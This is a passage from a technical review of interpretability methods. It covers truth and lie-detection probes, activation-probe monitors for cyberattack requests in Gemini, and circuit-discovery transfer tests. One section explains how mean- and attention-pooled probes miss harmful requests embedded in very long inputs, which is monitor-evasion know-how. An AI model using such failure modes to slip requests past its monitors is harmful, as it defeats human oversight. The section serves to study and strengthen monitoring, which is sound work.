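Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread. The two directions are about equally strong at that layer, so success on only four of six topics is unsurprising. Some of the failures they attribute to weak models may therefore come from the choice of layer. Model weakness remains a plausible explanation for Llama-2-7B, which Poulis and colleagues did not test. In that model, true and false statements separated clearly on only one topic, regardless of which layer Bao and colleagues examined.

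### What an AUROC above 0.5 can hide

Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar. As a control, they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained the four probes on its activations. The AUROCs were 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50, so two of the four would count as successes even though the model had learned nothing. All four probes scored 1.0 on the real model, and this contrast is good evidence that the signal comes from pretraining.

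The bar for passing matters most for the results on compound statements. The probes were trained on single statements and tested on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All four probes passed on every topic in Llama-3.1-8B, with noticeably better scores for "and" on three topics. However, a probe can pass both tests while ignoring the operator, so these results don't show that the model represents what "and" and "or" mean.

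Suppose the four combinations of true and false clauses are equally likely. One crude probe gives a score of 1 if the last clause is true and 0 otherwise. Another crude probe counts the true clauses.

| Clauses | Last-clause score | Clause count | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 2 | true | true |
| Only the first true | 0 | 1 | false | true |
| Only the second true | 1 | 1 | false | true |
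| Neither true | 0 | 0 | false | false |

For "and", the only true statement has a last-clause score of 1, and the three false ones have scores of 0, 1 and 0. The true statement scores higher than two of the false ones and ties with the other, so the AUROC is $(1+\tfrac12+1)/3\approx0.83$. For "or", the three true statements score 0, 1 and 1, and the only false statement scores 0, which again gives about 0.83. A probe that ignores the first clause therefore passes the threshold easily. Rebalancing the data so that half the statements are true does not change the AUROC, as long as the proportions of each clause combination within the true statements and within the false ones stay the same.

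The clause count does even better, with an AUROC of 1.0 for both operators. With "and", the true statement has a count of 2 and the false ones have at most 1. With "or", the true statements have at least 1 and the false one has 0. But the count is the same for "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain", which is false, and "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain", which is true. A linear probe could easily behave like this if the final activation contains separate information about whether each clause is true, since the probe would only have to add the two together.

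Pooling the two sets exposes the problem, because the probe now needs one threshold for both operators. A threshold between 1 and 2 classifies all four "and" statements correctly but misclassifies the two "or" statements with one true clause, while a threshold between 0 and 1 does so for the two "and" statements with one true clause. Both thresholds get 6 of the 8 statements right (75 percent), and no other threshold does better. The pooled AUROC is still 0.875, so reporting only that number would again make the probe look good.

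*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) interprets such scores using a floor, a ceiling and the headroom between them. The floor is the score achievable from some simpler information, and the ceiling is the score achievable from the full input. Only a score above the floor can be evidence of further computation. Here the simpler information is the truth of each clause without the operator. When "and" and "or" are scored separately, the floor and the ceiling are both 1.0, so there is no headroom and even a perfect score provides no evidence about the operator.

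Statements with exactly one true clause can distinguish a probe that reflects the operator from both crude probes. Changing only "and" to "or" in such a statement makes it true instead of false. Both crude probes give the two versions the same score, so their AUROC on these pairs is 0.5, while a probe that reflects the operator should get close to 1. Pairs with two true or two false clauses are still needed as a check. The operator doesn't affect their truth, but a probe that merely responds to the word "or" would still score the two versions differently.

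A linear probe trained on "and" and "or" statements together could still pass this test without the model having combined the operator with the clauses. The probe could learn to add 1 to the number of true clauses whenever it detects "or", which gets all eight statements right with a threshold of 1.5. The tester should therefore train the probe on single clauses only, as Bao and colleagues did, and keep its weights and threshold fixed. Including "exactly one of these is true" also helps. This is true when one clause is true but false when neither or both are, so no weighted sum of the clauses plus a constant can get all four combinations right.

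Negation has the same structure. "Not" makes a true claim false and a false claim true, so adding a constant for "not" can't capture its effect, just as adding up word scores can't describe "never fails". This may be why truth probes had trouble with negation but seemed to handle conjunction, where a probe could pass the test by adding up scores for the clauses.

Passing all of these checks would show that the operator's result is available in the activations. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses that result. Researchers can also use the design to test probes for other properties, by holding particular combinations of concepts out of training.

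### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that take several steps to check, as well as on statements joined by "and". Their probe trained on single statements about cities transferred well to conjunctions at layer 25, which is less surprising given the calculation above. It also did well on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which the model can treat as a conjunction.

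A probe trained on two-city lists transferred poorly to five-city lists, scoring 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore present, but along a different direction from the one found with the simpler statements. Adding up the matching cities is not enough to judge these statements, because a third match makes "exactly 2" false. In further experiments, the decline began with three-city lists.

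Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. Training on sums with two operations did not help much, since the AUROC on sums with three was below 0.65.

The cause of these failures is less clear. Poulis and colleagues point out that the harder statements are also longer. They also did not examine the models' answers, so there was no competence filter. A model with 8 billion parameters may be unable to check "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without writing down intermediate steps. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on new ones, so a low transfer score on this task means little.

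When Poulis and colleagues put an instruction to assess correctness before each statement, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, including negations and conjunctions. Without the instruction, transfer was weak. Probes trained without an instruction also did not transfer consistently to prompts that had one, so a tester has to either keep the prompt format fixed or test it as a separate variable.

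Researchers disagree about how general truth directions are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and narrow truth directions coexist. It cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percent accuracy on new kinds of data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that current probes often fail when a system prompt gives the model a persona that contradicts the facts, and also pick up spurious correlations. Those tests used single-turn conversations, so they don't show how probes perform in longer ones.

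### Lies that come earlier in a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 labelled statements into conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. They used three short formats that end with the assistant's claim, and made a longer version of each by adding unrelated small talk after the claim. All the conversations were written in advance, so "lie" here means a false statement.

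In Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, probes trained on single statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation format instead of bare statements did not fix this. The probes read the activation at the last token, which comes right at the end of the claim in a short conversation but at the end of the small talk in a longer one. At that point, information about the claim's truth is of little use to the model.

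As a simple remedy, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggested ending every training and test conversation with a fixed phrase that prompts the model to consider whether the conversation contains truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations in all three formats, but slightly worsened transfer between some of the short ones.

The closing phrase draws the model's attention back to the truth of what was said, and it also makes every input end with the same words. A control phrase that asks the model to count the letters in the conversation keeps the shared ending but removes the question about truth. Probes transferred better with the control than with no phrase, but worse than with the question about truth. The shared ending therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and the topic of the question accounts for the rest.

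*Did you lie?* (2026) takes the idea further with a later probe, which reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie in the last message". The median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82. Asking whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, gave 0.79 each, and the best wording varied by model. The exact wording seems to matter much less than the presence of a relevant question. Both remedies test something slightly different from the original probe, though, because the question prompts a computation that the model might not have done otherwise.

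The conversation study has two other limitations. Its longer conversations always have the small talk after the claim, so the conversation's length and the claim's distance from the end increase together. Putting the same small talk before the claim, as in the filler grid described earlier, would isolate the effect of length. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before applying the probe. This lets them compare directions without worrying about the threshold, but someone monitoring a single live conversation does not know which average to subtract. The subtraction also makes the failure on longer conversations more serious, because it would have removed any simple shift of all the scores, so such a shift can't explain the failure.

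### Retraining the probe on conversations

If a probe does not transfer to a new kind of input, the next step is to train a new one on that input. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) compared transferred probes with newly trained ones for detecting whether a question is answerable. They built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one requirement of a task per turn. A fixed rule labels each turn as underspecified until the user has given enough information, so the correct label depends on combining several messages.

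Probes trained on single-turn questions failed on these conversations. In the middle and late layers, where the probes normally work best, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of four models. Scores well below 0.5 again suggest that the probe's direction is reversed. In most conversations, a monitor using the probe would have signaled one to two turns too early that the user had said enough.

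Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.93 in all four models, but a classifier that saw only which words the user had typed, with no access to the model, did just as well. The probes' score alone is therefore not strong evidence that the models keep track of what is still missing. The position of the turn also partly predicted the answer, because later turns are more often complete. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns at the same position, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86.

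The retrained probe did not outperform the word-based classifier, which is the floor in Garg's terms. Its score is therefore no evidence that the models track the missing information, though they may still track it. A better test would use pairs of conversations with nearly the same words, where one leaves out a requirement and the other repeats or rephrases an irrelevant detail.

The ceiling can change between kinds of input too. Garg demonstrates this with small transformers trained to combine the results of several noisy studies into one estimate. A probe predicted how much total weight the studies deserved. Its $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the noise came mostly from a different source, which looks like a worse representation. But the best score achievable from the inputs had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the headroom that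 the probe recovered is

$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}},$$

which went from 0.78 to 0.82. The inputs had become less informative, and the probe was recovering about as much as before. In the conversations of Kamiński and colleagues, a rule fixes every label from the text, so lost information in the input is not an available excuse.

### A short request in a very long input

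In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on much longer inputs. They used short examples to train the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long tests, they placed a request before, after or within large amounts of program code. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

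Unlike the truth probes, these probes score every token and then pool the scores. The simplest kind takes the mean:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the weights still have to add up to 1 over the whole input.

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69 percent of the harmful requests on short inputs and 99.13 percent on long ones. The attention probe missed 9.98 percent on short inputs and 87.88 percent on long ones. The model itself could still recognise the requests. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly, it missed 8.58 percent on short inputs and 6.06 percent on long ones.

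A small calculation shows what averaging does. Suppose a request takes up 20 tokens that score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the pooled score is above 0. With 30 other tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{20\times4-30\times1}{50}=1,$$

and the probe catches the request. In an input of 100,000 tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{20\times4-99{,}980\times1}{100{,}000}\approx-0.999,$$

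and the probe misses it, although the request's own tokens score exactly the same as before.

With attention, the same problem still occurs, but only in longer inputs. Suppose the probe has learned to give each token of the request about 148 times the weight of any other token (a difference of 5 before the softmax). The request then receives 99 percent of the total weight in the short input but about 3 percent in the long one, because the long input has so many other tokens. The pooled score for the long input is about −0.86.

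Taking a maximum solves this problem. Kramár and colleagues combined attention with an idea from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The resulting probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, a window inside the request scores +4 whether the input has 50 tokens or 100,000.

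Maxima have the opposite weakness, because a longer input has more harmless windows that could score highly by chance. If each window has probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, and we treat $m$ separate windows as independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^m$. When $p$ is one in a million, this is about 0.0005 percent for 5 windows and 8.6 percent for 90,000 windows, roughly the number in a 900,000-token input. The table shows the measured results in percent.

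| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention over all tokens | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Trained with attention, highest single tokens | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 |
| Trained with maxima, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
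| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The two probes that missed none of the long requests are useless as monitors because they also flagged 44 and 82 percent of harmless long inputs. The probe in the last of these rows adds up the highest token scores from 20 learned scoring rules, or heads, and any of them can be high by chance. Averaging within a window before taking the maximum reduces this risk, because one odd token can no longer trigger a flag by itself. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed attention probe for their further experiments.

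These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. The rates alone can't show whether the failing probes had lost the signal or needed a different threshold for long inputs. In the example, the mean is −0.999 with the request and −1 without it, so a perfectly adjusted threshold would still separate them. In real text, ordinary variation between documents would be much larger than this 0.001 difference. Reporting the AUROC for long inputs alongside the error rates would help distinguish a lost signal from a poorly set threshold. The long and short requests also differed, so the comparison is not matched item by item, though this could hardly explain a rise from 10 to 88 percent.

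Training on long inputs also solved the problem (last row of the table), but it cost 22 times as much. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, stored in two bytes each, a single layer's activations for a 900,000-token input take up about 7 gigabytes of memory. The activations for the whole training set did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The windowed probe came close to the same error rates after training only on short inputs.

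Testing on short inputs would not have revealed the problem. Kramár and colleagues also compared their probes on a set of standard classification tasks in Gemma-2 9B, with training and test examples of the same kind. The plain attention probe did slightly better on these tasks than the windowed one.

### When the evidence is spread out

In the Gemini tests, the request stayed intact while the surrounding text grew, so the probe only had to detect one short passage. A 10-token window suits that task but may not suit one that requires combining several distant passages.

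McKenzie and colleagues found a different ranking on a task where context matters more. They trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether a conversation was high-stakes, meaning that the model's response could lead to serious harm. On six datasets that differed from the training data, attention and mean pooling were among the best methods. Using only the highest-scoring window did worse overall and came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to indicate the stakes. A probe that read only the last token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

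A windowed probe can still use information from outside its window, because each activation can carry information from earlier tokens. Suppose a patient's notes mention a blood thinner on the first page, and the patient asks on the last page whether to take aspirin. Neither is alarming alone, but the probe can detect the danger if the model has connected the two by the time it processes "aspirin". A tester could keep both passages fixed, add more text between them, and compare the results with a version that mentions a harmless vitamin instead of the blood thinner. Asking the model about the interaction at each distance would show whether it still makes the connection when the probe no longer detects it.

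## Testing circuits on variants of the same task

A probe may detect that a model has connected the blood thinner with the aspirin, but it does not show how the model made the connection. Researchers look for circuits to find that out. They find each circuit on a set of prompts, usually from one template, so they can test it by changing the prompts, keeping the task the same, and checking whether the circuit still accounts for the model's answers.

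### Finding and scoring a circuit

Most automatic methods score every connection on every prompt, average each connection's scores over the prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

The direct way to score a connection is to replace the signal it carries with the signal from a counterfactual prompt and measure the change in the output. This takes one run of the model per connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and Llama-3.1 8B has about a million. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one calculation of gradients:

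$$g(e)\approx(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\nabla_v m(x).$$

Here the connection $e$ runs from component $u$ to component $v$, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the prompt $x$, and $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. The gradient measures how sensitive the score $m$, usually a logit difference, is to the input of $v$. Researchers then keep either a fixed share of the connections, such as the top 5 percent, or the smallest set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80 percent.

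Two formulas for faithfulness are in common use. MIB's formula, given earlier, subtracts the logit difference of the fully ablated model from those of the circuit and the full model before dividing. Other studies use the plain ratio of the circuit's average logit difference, $m(C)$, to the full model's, $m(N)$:

$$f_{\text{ratio}}(C)=\frac{m(C)}{m(N)}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 1 for the circuit, and −2 for the fully ablated model. The last value is negative because the replacement activations come from a prompt with the other answer. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's gives 0.25, but MIB's formula gives 0.5 because the circuit is halfway between the ablated model and the full one. So scores from studies that use different formulas are not comparable.

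Both scores exceed 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The aim is to match the model, so a score of 1.3 is as poor a match as 0.7. A score above 1 usually means that components outside the circuit favour the wrong answer, so the circuit omits part of the model's computation.

MIB's formula also becomes unstable when the ablated model scores nearly as well as the full one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* excluded one comparison because this instability could shift a single circuit's score by about 1.2 when the researchers resampled the test prompts. An average near 1 can also result from a mix of prompts that score 0 and prompts that score 2, so Haklay and colleagues also report how often the circuit and the full model predict the same next token.

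### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The name task, which researchers call indirect object identification or IOI, has the best-known circuit. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

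Each step corresponds to a group of attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the final "to", four inhibition heads read this record and reduce the next group's attention to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The complete circuit of 26 heads reached 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. But a simpler circuit that left out two groups of heads had a logit difference only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit. One of the omitted groups reduces the model's preference for the right answer. The other consists of eight backup heads, which take over when the name movers are missing. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent.

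Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing any set of heads $K$ from the circuit should have the same effect as removing it from the full model. The discrepancy was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst set, they found discrepancies of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit was incomplete even on its own template.

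### A second mention of Mary

The three-step algorithm makes a clear prediction about some longer prompts. Suppose we add the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so the second step would remove both and leave nothing to output.

Wang and colleagues tested the full model, GPT-2, on prompts with a middle sentence that mentions Mary again. It wrongly rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent on the original prompts. The extra length did not cause the increase, since the error rate was only 0.4 percent when the middle sentence mentioned John instead. The algorithm correctly predicts that a second "Mary" makes errors more likely, but it does not explain how the model still gets most of these prompts right.

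In 2024, other researchers ran the circuit itself on prompts with one or two added sentences about Mary. The plain faithfulness ratio was 0.895 on the original prompts, 1.285 with one added sentence and 2.586 with two. The circuit therefore did better than the full model on the prompts where its algorithm should fail.

The ablation explains much of this. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, each part is a head at a particular position, and the duplicate-token heads are included only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the tester replaces their output with an average over prompts that contain three unrelated names and no repeats. The circuit then lacks the information that Mary occurred twice, so only John is marked as a duplicate and the circuit predicts "Mary". In the full model, the inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the information that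 makes these prompts difficult, and the high score is weak evidence of how the model handles them.

The circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* are a useful comparison because they include a component at all positions or not at all. One of the variants also mentions Mary a second time ("Mary was talking on the phone"). On this variant, seven GPT-2 circuits scored between 0.37 and 0.89, and none did better than the model. This fits the explanation, although the study also used the other formula and a different ablation.

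The 2024 researchers also reran circuit discovery on the longer prompts. The new circuits contained every component of the original and added some connections. But the same heads can run a different algorithm, so this overlap doesn't establish that the original explanation holds. For example, induction heads normally find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In the name circuit, according to Wang and colleagues, the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Support for the three-step account on the longer prompts would require evidence that each group of heads still does its assigned job there.

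### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tested transfer much more widely. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared only variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of names, the word order or the vocabulary. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept the top 5 percent of connections, and tested the circuit on 200 other prompts.

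A circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$ fails to transfer to variant $j$ if it scores clearly worse there than the circuit found on $j$ itself:

$$f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)>\max(\epsilon_i,\epsilon_j).$$

$D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$. The noise level $\epsilon$ comes from repeatedly drawing two resamples of a variant's test prompts and comparing the same circuit's scores on them. The table shows the number of pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

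| Task | Variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (IOI) | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating a sequence | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Poor model performance does not explain this. GPT-2 gets only 61 percent of the three-name prompts right, and Qwen gets 68 percent of the prompts with two boxes, but Llama gets at least 80 percent on every variant with a published accuracy. Even so, only 26 of Llama's 66 pairs transferred both ways, while 37 transferred one way and 3 neither way.

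The direction of transfer matters to anyone who finds a circuit on simple prompts and wants to rely on it for harder ones. In the three-name variant mentioned earlier, two people give a drink to the third, whose name is the answer.

| Model | Two-name circuit on three names | Three-name circuit on three names | Three-name circuit on two names | Two-name circuit on two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
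| GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In all three models, the circuit from the harder prompts worked on the easier ones, but not vice versa. The three-step algorithm applies equally well to both variants, so describing it correctly does not guarantee that researchers have found every component the model needs when there are more names.

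The variants of the box task are particularly well matched. Each prompt lists eight objects and their boxes ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H, …") and then asks about one of the boxes. The variants differ only in that box's position in the list, so length and wording stay the same. In Qwen, the circuit for the first box scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) The overlap between circuits also fell steadily as the boxes got farther apart in the list.

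Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions come from the name task. In three of them, one in each model, the only change was from names to labels such as "Person X", so the prompt ends with "gave a drink to Person". Changing the vocabulary can therefore do more damage than adding a name, possibly because the word before the answer, "Person", has already occurred three times, which gives the model another way to look up the answer.

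However, the counts depend heavily on the criterion for failure. A transfer fails if its score falls short by more than the noise, even if the shortfall is small. On the addition task, two of the five pairs count as one-way, although no transferred circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the target variant's own circuit. Scores that are too high also don't count as failures. In Qwen, the circuit from lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, which counts as a successful transfer even though the circuit clearly does not match the model.

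Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two changes are combined. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. The circuits transferred fairly well when either the prompts or the type of expected answer changed, but often failed when both changed, even when the full model could still do the task. Rerunning circuit discovery on the new task produced more accurate circuits than the transferred ones.

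Some models may have more stable circuits than others. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared the heads that matter for recalling easy facts with those that matter for a mix of easy and harder ones. The most important heads changed in two of three Pythia models but stayed the same in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes this stability to the way Qwen's heads share some of their parameters. But in the table, 46 of Qwen2.5-7B's 60 pairs failed in at least one direction. Its most important head was in the first layer for both facts and names, so ablating that head may damage everything the model does, in which case its stability wouldn't show that it explains either task.

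### One circuit for two mechanisms

Averaging scores over a set of prompts can hide that the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. Suppose one connection scores 10 on addition and 0 on boxes, another scores 0 on addition and 10 on boxes, and all the others score 3 on both. Over an even mixture of the two, the first two connections average 5 and the others 3. A circuit made of the highest-scoring connections therefore includes both specialised connections, although the model doesn't use both on any single prompt.

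The mixed-task experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* shows this with real tasks. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes. A circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 28 percent were in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the box circuit and 2 percent in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its two good scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

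This does not always happen. With plain edge attribution patching, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. Averaging scores across prompts may also exclude a mechanism that few prompts use. If only 5 percent of the prompts contain a negation, a connection that scores 10 on those and 0 elsewhere averages 0.5, well below connections that score 3 on every prompt. The resulting circuit could have high average faithfulness and still omit the components that handle "not".

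As a remedy, the researchers propose grouping the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they list the connections that account for 99 percent of its total attribution, compress this list to 20 numbers, and cluster prompts with similar numbers. They then find one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of the name and sequence tasks in GPT-2, this method produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task.

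Within a single task, clustering worked best for the seven pairs of variants that differed most clearly, those that had failed to transfer in either direction. The clusters mostly separated the two variants in these pairs. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly specialised in different variants, and in a fifth they did so more weakly. Random groups of prompts showed a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

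For these tests within a task, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written, but in ordinary text that number is unknown. The method relies on accurate attribution scores for each prompt, and it remains unclear how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. The clusters are therefore best treated as guesses about where the mechanism changes, which a transfer test should then check.

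### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Averaging over prompts is also harder when their token positions do not align. Many methods instead add up each connection's scores over all positions, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Haklay and colleagues identify a second error that occurs even without cancellation. A connection with an effect of 0.01 at each of 1,000 positions totals 10 and ranks above a connection with an effect of 5 at the one position that matters. On the name task in GPT-2, ranking connections by the sum of their absolute scores rather than by their highest score at any position changed 17.5 percent of the top one percent. Using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.6 percent.

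Their position-aware method scores each connection separately at each position, as well as the links by which a head reads from earlier tokens. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine where to attend, then collects a value from there. The method changes one query, key or value at a time, recalculates the head's output, and uses the gradient to estimate the effect on the answer. On the task of completing the year in which a war ended, the method found circuits of similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

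For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues use the schema of labelled stretches described earlier. A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt. It did better when also told which tokens most influenced the model under study. With this information, it put the first two and last two digits of the starting year in separate stretches, as the human-written schema did, while without it, the whole year became a single stretch. Circuits based on the better schemas were about as faithful as those based on human-written ones. The method also worked on 33 templates of sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them".

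This solution would work less well on long inputs. The method still adds up positive and negative scores within each stretch, so a stretch of 500 tokens could bring back both errors. The pipeline also discards up to 10 percent of prompts because they do not fit the schema, and these may well have the most unusual structure.

Position-aware circuits are also harder to transfer. If the new prompt has an extra clause, the circuit does not specify which components to keep at that clause's positions. Ablating all of them can make the task artificially easy, as it did with the second "Mary", while keeping all of them adds components outside the original circuit. A tester could report both scores. A large gap between them would mean that the result depends partly on how the tester treats the new clause.

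### Several circuits for one task

Transfer tests usually treat the circuit from each variant as *the* circuit for that variant. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternatives. They used a method that learns by gradient descent which connections to keep, and added a penalty for reusing connections from a previous circuit $R$:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{\sum_{e\in R}p_e}{|E|},$$

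where $E$ is the set of all connections and $p_e$ is roughly the probability of keeping connection $e$.

Two circuits for the name task in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the connections in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Among 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6 percent, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

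Other methods also gave varying circuits. The circuit ACDC found depended on the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, and edge attribution patching found different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in the normal model, but their results leave room for doubt. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the second circuit worked independently in the normal model, one would expect the model to keep answering correctly. Either the 96 connections it shares with the first circuit are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the tester turns off the rest of the model.

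The smallest circuit they found illustrates the second possibility. Its three connections lead from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and it gets 86.7 percent of the names right. Wang and colleagues had classified the same head as one that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With everything else at zero, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend about equally to all earlier words. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is what happens, the circuit only counts mentions, and it should fail when the prompt mentions Mary a second time. A search that can switch thousands of connections on and off may construct a shortcut that the full model does not rely on.

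The alternative circuits make the results on variants harder to interpret, because the noise level in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of circuit. Circuits found on two halves of the *same* variant had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either). The seven pairs that failed both ways had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, which is lower, but the gap is smaller than it would be if circuits from the same variant agreed perfectly. Several of their failures were also narrow. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for the eighth box fell short on the fourth by 0.059, just above the noise level of 0.053.

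A fairer baseline would be to repeat circuit discovery on different samples of the original variant and measure how well those circuits transfer to one another. A shortfall on the new variant would then count as a failure only if it were larger than the shortfall in this baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most of the repeated runs. In their copying experiment, this was a practical way to separate the stable part of a circuit from connections that the algorithm selected by chance.

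## Testing a proposed algorithm as the number of items grows

Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, as the alternative circuits for the name task did, so a list of connections is hard to refute. A proposed algorithm is easier to test because it specifies what the model looks up at each step, and therefore which wrong answer the model should give when a researcher changes one of those steps. Entity binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together, is a good test case. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model has to answer "Who loves pie?" with "Ann" rather than "Pete".

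### The positional account

According to the positional account, the model uses "pie" to determine that the question is about the second pair, then retrieves that pair's name. The early evidence came from very short lists.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They averaged the difference between the second country's activations and the first's over many prompts with different names and countries. They then added this average difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. LLaMA 30B then answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Applying the same method to the names also swapped the answers, and when both changes were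 made at once, their effects cancelled out. Random vectors of the same size changed almost nothing. The difference seems to mark the order of the pairs rather than exact token positions, because moving the activations to other positions hardly affected the answers.

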